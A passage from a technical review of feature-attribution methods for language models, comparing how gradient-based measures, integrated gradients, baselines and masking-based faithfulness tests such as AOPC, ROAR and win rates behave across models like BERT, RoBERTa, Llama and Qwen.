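A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model that writes an answer produces a new token at every step. Each token can have its own explanation, and each becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so an importance measure can correctly give them high scores. But if someone wants to know which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", the answer should be "black".

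Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, an open language model, on 120 factual questions. The method gave 29% of the total absolute score to the tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to formatting tokens. Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed, so that they still influenced the prediction but could receive no score. The ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

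This can mislead a developer who is investigating a false statement in a summary. The source document may have led the model to write the words just before the false one, but if most of the score falls on those words, the document may seem to have had little to do with the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores for generated tokens as if they explained the role of the prompt.

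Holding the generated text fixed doesn't reveal that indirect influence either. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that traces it. They score every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or generated, for its influence on each new sentence. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, then

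$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

gives the total influence along all routes. For example, suppose a model reads two prompt sentences and writes an intermediate step that depends entirely on the first. Its final answer depends 80% on that step and 20% on the second prompt sentence. Direct scores give the first prompt sentence 0 and the second 0.2. CAGE gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B) and two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B). The tasks were repeating selected facts from a list, solving maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and answering questions that require several steps. For each of five underlying importance measures, they compared it with the usual approach of adding up the direct scores for the prompt.

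On the maths problems, the CAGE paper measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%. The abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but coverage assumes that the model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true. The paper tested faithfulness separately by deleting prompt sentences from the highest score down and measuring how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in every comparison, with an average improvement of 16% on the maths problems and 11% for the 8B models on the other two tasks.

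The gain in coverage depended heavily on the underlying measure. For integrated gradients, it averaged only about 4% across the four models, and coverage fell slightly on two of them. For a method that replaces one sentence at a time, coverage rose by 67% to 131%. Redundancy could explain the difference, though Walker and Ewetz didn't test this. Once a model has generated an intermediate result, the final answer can draw on that result or the prompt sentence, so removing the prompt sentence alone may change little. CAGE recovers the prompt sentence's influence through the intermediate step.

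CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. It also treats influence as passing linearly from step to step. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the results considerably worse. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, using a matrix of each earlier token's direct contribution to each later one.

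Nguyen argues that CAGE and the methods it outperformed explain different things, so they aren't really competitors. Direct scores can be faithful to how the prompt affects the answer once the reasoning has been written. A developer who also wants to know how the prompt shaped the reasoning has to include the prompt's indirect effects on the answer through that reasoning.

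## Settings that change what the "same" method measures

Two researchers can report results for "gradient-times-input" or "integrated gradients" after computing different quantities. For either method, the researcher has to choose which output to differentiate and how to reduce each token's gradient, a vector that often has hundreds of entries, to one number. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline and a number of steps. These choices can change a result as much as changing the model does, yet papers often mention them only in an appendix.

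### From a vector to one number

Suppose embeddings have three entries. The token "dull" has gradient (0, −4, 0) and embedding (1, −0.5, 2). "Plot" has gradient (2, 2, −1) and embedding (0.5, −1, 1).

| Score | dull | plot | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 4 | 5 | plot |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 4 | 3 | dull |
| Mean of the gradient | −1.33 | 1 | plot |
| Dot product with the embedding | 2 | −2 | dull |
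| L2 norm of the entry-by-entry products | 2 | 2.45 | plot |

The L2 norm gives more weight to a single large entry than the L1 norm does, and the mean lets positive and negative entries cancel.

The last two rows are both called gradient-times-input. Denil and colleagues used the dot product, while Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, take the L2 norm of the products. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, add up the squares of the products and do the same for integrated gradients. Squaring removes the sign, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, adds up the signed entries of integrated gradients and then takes the absolute value. Taking the absolute value of the dot products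 in the table would produce a tie.

Even squaring a norm can change how a method ranks words. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) score a whole word by adding up its token scores, so they use the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm. Suppose one word has two tokens whose gradients each have an L2 norm of 2, and another has one token whose gradient has an L2 norm of 3. Adding the norms ranks the first word higher, 4 to 3, but adding their squares ranks the second higher, 9 to 8. Arras and colleagues tried both the L1 and squared L2 versions and reported only the better one, but a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which version is better.

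### Why the mean fails on BERT

In Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts, the choice between the L1 and L2 norms hardly mattered, but using the mean gave very different results. For BERT, the norms had a precision of .87 to 1.00, compared with .38 to .45 for the mean of the logit's gradient. The mean also did worse than the norms for the LSTM on film reviews, but on Toxicity it ranked a lone shortcut token first more often than the L2 norm did (59% of texts against 37%).

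Bastings and colleagues don't explain the result for BERT, but it follows from layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. Adding the same constant $c$ to every entry of a token's embedding therefore can't change BERT's output:

$$f(x_i + c\,\mathbf{1}) = f(x_i) \ \text{ for every } c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = 0$$

The entries of each token's gradient add up to zero, so their mean is zero no matter how much the token matters. In practice, the computed mean is a small rounding error. This error tends to be larger in magnitude for tokens with large gradients, but it is about as likely to be negative as positive. A shortcut token would therefore rank at the top a little less than half the time and near the bottom otherwise.

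A small irregularity in the results supports this explanation. For a classifier with one logit, switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every gradient in a text by the same positive number, so it can't change the ranking. The LSTM's results for the mean stayed the same, but BERT's changed slightly, from .41 to .43 in one case and from .38 to .34 in another, as one would expect if the scores were rounding errors.

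The same cancellation occurs in GPT-2 but not in Llama, whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean. The mean gradient can therefore be useless on one transformer and informative on another.

### A test that found only one shortcut in eight

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted the word "dragon" in positive film reviews and "lizard" in negative ones, in 30% of the training examples. For a BERT classifier, the gradient gave the planted word the highest score in 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients did so in 13.5%. Based on these results, both methods seem nearly useless for finding shortcuts.

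Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor results to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' use of the mean to turn gradients into scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the mean over the L2 norm to see which words counted for and against a label, and they cited Atanasova and colleagues as evidence that the mean works.

That evidence was probably about a different measure. Atanasova and colleagues found the mean almost as good as the L2 norm for BERT's gradients. On e-SNLI, the mean scored .77 and the L2 norm .78, averaged over faithfulness and their other criteria. A signed mean consisting of rounding errors could hardly have scored so well. They may have averaged absolute values, which ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does. Captum, a software library for importance measures, returns absolute gradients by default.

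The mean is a convincing reason to distrust the gradient's 12.1%, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues' BERT classifier had a precision of .41 with the mean on a very similar task. One difference is that "dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the real sentiment of the review, so the classifier could also use the reviewer's own words, which may sometimes have mattered more than the planted one. The mean also doesn't explain the 13.5% for integrated gradients if Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the finished products, since that gives the standard ranking. A poor baseline is a more likely cause there.

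The planted words did influence the classifier's internal vectors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also compared the training reviews whose vectors were most and least similar to those of a test review, and trained a simple model to tell the two groups apart by their words. This model identified the planted word in 99% of cases. With the same settings, the gradient also did much better on real ratings, placing a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of IMDB reviews that contained a rating. However, a rating such as "8/10" contains two numbers that would count.

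### Logits, probabilities and steps

Unlike the gradient norm and gradient-times-input, integrated gradients can rank tokens differently when it explains the probability instead of the logit. With a sigmoid $\sigma$, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \sigma(f) = \sigma(f)\,\big(1 - \sigma(f)\big)\,\nabla f$$

The factor in front of $\nabla f$ is 0.25 when the logit is 0 and about 0.007 when it is 5. At any one input, this factor is the same for all tokens, but it changes along the path from the baseline. Explaining the probability therefore gives the most weight to points where the predicted probability is near 0.5.

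The table shows the precision of integrated gradients for BERT with 100 steps, from Bastings and colleagues.

| Baseline and output | SST2, single token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | Toxicity, single token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors, either output | .29 | .31 | .59 | .41 |
| Mask tokens, logit | .71 | .71 | .99 | .69 |
| Mask tokens, probability | .48 | .56 | .80 | .27 |
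| Padding tokens, logit | .79 | .14 | .28 | .36 |
| Padding tokens, probability | .81 | .10 | .21 | .16 |

On IMDB, the same method applied to the same model found the shortcut token in 21% of reviews with one combination of settings and 99% with another. Padding was the best baseline for the single token on SST2 but the worst for the ordered pair, so choosing a baseline using the simpler test would have led to a poor choice for the harder one.

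Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The main exception was BERT with mask tokens, the probability and the token-in-context shortcut used together, where precision rose from .37 to .48 on SST2 and from .34 to .47 on IMDB. Far fewer than 100 steps may not be enough. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses eight and Liu and colleagues use 20, and with so few, the scores add up only approximately to the change in output.

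With more than two classes, the choice of output can affect even the plain gradient. The gradient of the probability $p_c$ is then

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla f_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k\Big)$$

If a word raises every logit equally, the gradient of each logit with respect to that word is nonzero, but the gradient of each probability is zero. This matters for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit for three gradient-based measures but the probability for removal, so the gradient-based results could differ from the removal results because of the output used rather than the method.

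For a language model, researchers also have to decide which token's logit to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses the word that actually came next, while *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses the token that the model considered most likely. Liu and colleagues show that a target token isn't necessary. One of their measures is the L2 norm of the gradient of the final hidden vector's length. That length controls how sharply the model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, where a more negative change means a more faithful measure. For Qwen 2.5 3B on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, this measure scored −1.55, compared with −1.34 for the gradient norm of the correct token's logit. For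 Gemma 3 4B on translation, it did slightly worse than the logit gradient norm, at −0.99 against −1.06.

### What counts as "no information"

The baseline is meant to represent a text without information, but a network treats an input as empty only if it learned to do so in training. A zero vector doesn't correspond to any token. Networks normally exclude padding from attention, so training doesn't push them toward a neutral response to it. BERT's pretraining used mask tokens to mark missing words, but fine-tuning for classification usually doesn't include them.

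Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is why LIME worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token, which fine-tuning did include. On SST2 with the token-in-context shortcut, LIME's precision was .88 with unknown-word tokens and .62 with mask tokens. They report integrated gradients on BERT only with zero, mask and padding baselines, so it isn't clear whether unknown-word tokens would help there too.

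The LSTM was less sensitive to the baseline than BERT. For single-token shortcuts on SST2 and IMDB, precision was at least .99 whether the baseline was zero vectors, unknown-word tokens or padding, as long as the method explained the logit. For two-token shortcuts on Toxicity, zero vectors worked best, with a precision of .95, compared with .67 to .78 for the alternatives. Zero vectors work less well for BERT because layer normalisation largely undoes the shrinking of the embeddings along the path.

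*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares zero vectors, mask tokens, padding and the average embedding as baselines for RoBERTa. It recommends a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, because the scores then add up to the output for the actual input. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the baseline contains no information, since a review with equally strong praise and criticism could also produce a logit of zero.

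The same paper describes a "sequential" version of integrated gradients that replaces one word at a time with a mask token and leaves the other words unchanged. Since only that word changes along the path, completeness requires its score to equal the change in output when the word is masked. The method therefore takes many steps to approximate this change, which two forward passes would give exactly.

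Mask tokens represent "no information" more plausibly in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens throughout training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses them as the baseline for this reason, and argues that the path from baseline to input runs through states the model was trained on. This is true of the two ends, but the points in between blend a mask with a word and don't match any token in the vocabulary.

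Models that predict the next token have no trained equivalent. Liu and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline and think that the path from baseline to input partly explains the weak results of integrated gradients. They saw distortions near the baseline from attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. Zhang and colleagues avoid the baseline by combining a text's gradients with those of similar texts from the dataset, but a word's score then depends partly on those other texts. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison because, they argued, there is no criterion for choosing the baseline without a known correct explanation.

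### Differences that remain with fixed settings

Different settings could account for much of the disagreement about integrated gradients on BERT, but they don't explain the contrast between BERT and the LSTM. Gradient-times-input, computed as a dot product, needs no baseline or steps, and for these classifiers the choice of output can't affect its rankings. It still found single-token shortcuts far more reliably in the LSTM than in BERT. With integrated gradients, the LSTM using a zero-vector baseline and the logit as output did at least as well in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut as BERT did with the best configuration tested for each.

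The same setting can also mean different things in two models, as the zero baseline shows. Gradient-times-input fails on BERT partly because of the dot product, since the version with the L2 norm did well in Atanasova and colleagues' tests. In such cases the result depends on the combination of model and setting, so one can't attribute a fixed share of it to either.

The number of steps probably doesn't explain Madsen and colleagues' better results with integrated gradients on RoBERTa, since it made no difference to precision for BERT with zero vectors. The choice of which embeddings to scale towards zero could still matter.

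Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison with fixed settings, testing six language models on LAMBADA and on German–English translation. They used a baseline of zero vectors and 20 steps for integrated gradients, and L2 norms for the other two measures. More negative scores are again better, and the standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model | LAMBADA: gradient norm | LAMBADA: gradient-times-input | LAMBADA: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient norm | Translation: gradient-times-input | Translation: integrated gradients |
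|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.30 | −1.28 | −1.19 | −1.06 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.16 | −1.12 | −0.69 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.68 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −1.24 | −1.35 | −1.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.01 | −1.11 | −1.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.69 | −1.30 | −1.36 | −0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.78 | −1.70 | −1.50 | −1.06 | −1.17 | −1.34 |

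On LAMBADA, the gradient norm was the best of the three measures for both Llama models and the worst for both Qwen models. Integrated gradients matched gradient-times-input on Qwen but did much worse on the larger Llama. These differences also appeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zero vectors. The gradient norm and gradient-times-input were much closer than in the planted-shortcut tests, probably in part because both used an L2 norm here.

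The results for Gemma are less secure because integrated gradients' lead on translation with the larger model depended on the replacement. With padding, the three measures scored between −0.42 and −0.43 on that task. Liu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients led because most of that model's layers attend only to nearby tokens, but the lead disappeared with padding even though the model and its explanations were the same.

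## How much of the variation comes from the test

Integrated gradients led on the larger Gemma model because of the test, and differences between models could arise in the same way. If two models react differently to damaged text, one can score higher even when their explanations are equally faithful.

### What the scores depend on

Comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's output when testers remove the top-scored tokens, has a counterpart called **sufficiency**, the fall when they keep only those tokens. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Both depend on how many tokens count as "top". To avoid choosing a number, testers often remove tokens one at a time and average the fall over all $N$ steps, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

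$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ tokens in the order})\big]$$

Removing tokens from the highest score down gives an average comprehensiveness. Removing them from the lowest score up gives a version of sufficiency.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the range of possible scores depends on the model. They use four small functions that each take four inputs, all equal to 1, and output 1.

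| How the evidence combines | Output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, spread out | $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds up, concentrated | $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either word of a pair suffices | $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both words of a pair needed | $0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

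The first two functions are linear, so the correct importance scores are known. Removing the first function's inputs one at a time in the correct order lowers the output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second function's average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the scores differ only because the second function relies mostly on one input. In the last two rows, even the best possible order for the third function scores lower than the worst order for the fourth.

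RACU, the summary score of Recursive ROAR, has the same weakness even though it subtracts a random curve. If we treat the outputs of the two linear functions as a model's performance, perfect explanations get a RACU of 25% and 55%. RACU's ideal measure removes all the information in the first step, which is impossible when the evidence is spread out.

Real classifiers differ as much as these functions do. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models.

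Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires checking all $N!$ orders, so for longer texts beam search approximates the limits by keeping only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but AG News, a news topic dataset, needed 1,000.

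Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithfully explained, but it rarely changed which method looked best for a given model. On AG News, the rankings by comprehensiveness before and after rescaling correlated at .25 for models and .90 for methods. In the 2021 results, the film-review reversal between gradient-times-input and the gradient norm concerns the order of the two measures within each model, so limits that apply equally to both measures can't cause it, though they can make one model's scores higher overall.

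Large differences between models also remained after rescaling. On long Yelp reviews, all eight methods that Edin and colleagues tested scored substantially higher on comprehensiveness for a BERT classifier than for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDB. The best method, DecompX, which traces contributions through every component of a transformer, scored .75 for BERT and .44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that words contribute independently.

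Even after rescaling, however, the average score of a random order depends on how the function combines words. It is 0.33 when either word suffices and 0.67 when both are needed. Part of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa could therefore still come from how they combine words, and comparing each model's score with those of random orders would help show how much.

### Masked text is unlike the training data

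In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of similar accuracy on four datasets. They masked tokens in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens they had to mask, and a text whose label never changes scores zero.

| Dataset | F1: BERT | F1: RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | Fidelity: RoBERTa | Label never changed: BERT | Label never changed: RoBERTa |
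|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's, although they were about equally accurate. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. A model that still labels the shortened comment harmless is arguably right, but it gets the lowest possible score.

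The last two columns suggest a simple cause for the gap. The label never changed for 9% of comments with BERT, about the share that are toxic, and for 86% with RoBERTa, close to the share that are harmless. This would happen if BERT labelled fully masked text toxic and RoBERTa labelled it harmless. Neither model was trained on fully masked text, so the difference in fidelity may mostly reflect the arbitrary labels they give it.

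Masking more words can also partly undo the effect of masking earlier ones. In an SST-2 example, a classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 72%, but masking two more words raised it to 95%. The label never changed, even though the explanation had found the three most influential words.

Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for masked and intact texts to check how unusual masked texts are. On SST-2, where texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved the vectors far from those of ordinary reviews. BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors moved by different amounts, and on the Wikipedia comments RoBERTa's moved less. Crothers and colleagues recommend calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking" and not using it to compare models, but they consider it useful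 for comparing explanations of a single model.

### Retraining and class leakage

Retraining on masked text, as Recursive ROAR does, is meant to make the masks familiar to the model, but the new model can also learn from the pattern of masks, which can reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage and give the example of the word "bad". Their importance scores explain the true label, so "bad" scores high in negative reviews and they mask it there. It stays visible in positive reviews, where it may be part of "not bad". A new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive.

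Suppose 30 of 50 negative reviews contain "bad" and 5 of 50 positive ones do. Before masking, 30 of the 35 reviews that contain the word are negative. After testers mask it in the negative reviews only, all 5 reviews that still contain it are positive, so its presence now perfectly predicts a positive review.

Explaining the predicted label instead would make the test depend on the model's accuracy, because masking the words behind a wrong prediction could improve the model's performance. Madsen and colleagues therefore accept the leakage. They argue that it can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. They also argue that recomputing the scores helps, because a word that has become a clue to the other label should soon be masked too.

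An error in one direction can still distort comparisons if it affects some measures or tasks more than others. In a classifier with a single logit, the slope for one label is minus the slope for the other. The gradient norm and the absolute value of gradient-times-input therefore select the same words whichever label they explain, so this kind of leakage can't occur. It can occur in tasks with three or more labels, which may be why Madsen and colleagues saw leakage mainly on the bAbI tasks and, in the non-recursive version of the test, on SNLI. The two most striking negative scores for integrated gradients, for the LSTM on SNLI and for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, both come from such tasks. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, performance even rose slightly after 60% of the tokens had been masked.

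### Models trained to accept masks

Testers can avoid retraining if the original model already handles masked text. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa to do this. In every training batch, they left half of the texts intact and masked a random share, from 0% to 100%, of the tokens in the other half. On average across 16 datasets, accuracy on intact texts did not fall.

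A statistical test checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the model by comparing the model's internal vectors for them with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. After the new training, the test almost never flagged texts masked by importance as unusual. After ordinary fine-tuning, it often did, and the model did worse on fully masked texts than always picking the most common label would.

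They then ran Recursive ROAR without the retraining. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, integrated gradients had a RACU of 100.9%, compared with −27.9% in the 2021 study. (RACU can exceed 100% when a partly masked text misleads the model more than a fully masked one.) On diabetes and all three bAbI tasks, where integrated gradients had been the worst of the three gradient-based measures, it now scored about as high as the gradient norm or higher. Part of the earlier evidence that integrated gradients suits some tasks and not others therefore disappeared when the test changed.

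The new training changed the model as well as the test, so these results don't show which was responsible. Madsen and colleagues suspect that a model trained to tolerate missing words may also have more informative gradients. They could not test the same measures on an ordinary RoBERTa for comparison, because masked text would again have been unfamiliar to it.

Considerable variation remained even with the new training. The table gives RACU in per cent for two sizes of RoBERTa, using the absolute values of gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. MNLI is a dataset similar to SNLI, and the task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

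| Dataset | Base: gradient norm | Base: gradient-times-input | Base: integrated gradients | Large: gradient norm | Large: gradient-times-input | Large: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40.4 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 32.4 | 18.0 | 51.6 |
| MNLI | 49.6 | 32.0 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 25.4 | 44.2 |
| CoLA | 43.4 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| BoolQ | 50.1 | 21.3 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 10.8 | 30.3 |
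| Diabetes | 91.8 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 88.7 |

Differences between rows are hard to interpret because RACU also rises when a model relies on fewer words. Madsen and colleagues take the high scores on diabetes as a sign that only a few words decide the label. Comparisons within a row and model are safer. On CoLA, the gradient norm scored 14 points higher than integrated gradients for the smaller model but 2.5 points lower for the larger one, so model size can change which measure is better.

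Gradient-times-input was the worst measure in every row for both model sizes, and it also did poorly on BERT in other tests. Its sign was part of the problem. When the signs were kept, it scored −12.2% on SST-2 for the smaller model, which is worse than chance, while integrated gradients rose to 105.6%. This supports the earlier suggestion that on such transformers a word's gradient-times-input score can be large but have an unreliable sign.

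### Softer masks

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to keep damaged text closer to real text by removing only part of each token. Instead of masking a word entirely, they set a random share of the entries in its embedding to zero. To measure soft comprehensiveness, they remove each entry of a token with a score of 0.8 with a probability of 0.8. If $\tilde x$ is the damaged input and $p$ the probability of the original prediction, then

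$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ p(x) - p(\tilde x)\big)}{\max\big(0,\ p(x) - p(\text{all zeros})\big)}$$

The denominator adjusts for how strongly a model reacts to an empty input. Soft sufficiency uses those probabilities to keep entries instead of removing them.

They judged each test by how often it rated a real explanation above random scores for the same text. This share was .529 for soft comprehensiveness and .394 for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, it was .462 for the soft version and .349 for the ordinary one. The soft tests did better, but even .529 is barely above the .5 expected by chance. Ties counted as failures, which may have lowered all four figures. The criterion also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random scores, but Madsen and colleagues, as well as Basu and Chakraborty, had found cases where gradient-based explanations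 were no more faithful than random ones.

The choice of test also changed which methods looked good. DeepLIFT beat random scores more often than the other four methods under soft comprehensiveness (.561), but ranked second to last under ordinary comprehensiveness (.372). The results varied more across tasks than across methods. Zhao and Aletras used BERT for two of the tasks, SciBERT (a BERT trained on scientific text) for one and RoBERTa for another, so the variation across tasks may come from the model as well as the task.

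Another problem with soft masks is that the size of the scores determines how much text remains. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.16. The rankings are the same, but when the test keeps words in proportion to their scores, it keeps 1.8 words on average for the first method and 1.22 for the second. The first may get a better sufficiency score just because the model receives more of the text. This effect can also produce a difference between models if a method's scores are larger on one model than on another.

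*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, the second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so the two methods should get equal results, and with equal targets they do. Repeating the test for many values of $\pi$ shows whether a method does well with a little text or only with a lot.

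The paper also separates two effects of removing a word. One version of the test lets the model recompute its attention weights after the removal, while the other keeps the original weights, so that its result mainly reflects the loss of the word's content. Two models could get different results in the first version because one redirects its attention more effectively.

The paper evaluates a new method, Grad-ELLM, with these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each layer, Grad-ELLM multiplies the entries of each token's value vector by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, then sums the products. It weights the result by how well the token matches the query and sets negative totals to zero. Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The methods therefore still differed when they kept equal amounts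 of text, and which one to prefer still depended on whether the test measured comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

### Random sets and two ways to remove words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and rely on win rates against random sets of tokens. They score each set by how much of the prediction it preserves:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

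In their worked example, the score for "positive" is 0.78 with the full text, 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text, so retention is $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. If this retention is higher than that of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. The p-value for a single text is one more than the number of random sets that do at least as well, divided by 51, which here is $5/51 = 0.098$.

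Random sets damage the text about as much as the explanation does, so comparing against them largely cancels out a model's general reaction to short or broken text. The way the model combines words still matters, because redundant evidence can lower the win rate of a correct explanation. In the function where either word of a pair suffices, four of the six possible pairs of inputs preserve the full output. Even a perfect choice therefore beats only two of the six outright, and its average win rate is 67% if ties are broken at random. When both words of a pair are needed, that rate is 92%.

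To see whether the form of damage matters, Basu and Chakraborty ran every test twice, once deleting the unwanted tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other texts. They did not use replacements that appeared on a list of words that would reveal the label. The table shows attention's win rates as percentages, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
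|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
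| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. In 5 of the 28 cases, whether attention passed that threshold depended on the removal method. Most win rates on IMDB's long reviews were higher with replacement than with deletion, probably because deleting 80% of such a review leaves very unnatural text.

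Much of the variation between models did not depend on the removal method. On IMDB, Qwen had the highest win rate and GPT-2 the lowest with both methods. On e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate held up for Llama 3.1 and was almost identical with both methods for Llama 3.2 (83.7% and 83.4%). However, masks were unsuitable for GPT-2, which was not trained with them. On 100 SST-2 examples, its gradient win rate was 53% with deletion but 22% with either unknown-word or padding tokens.

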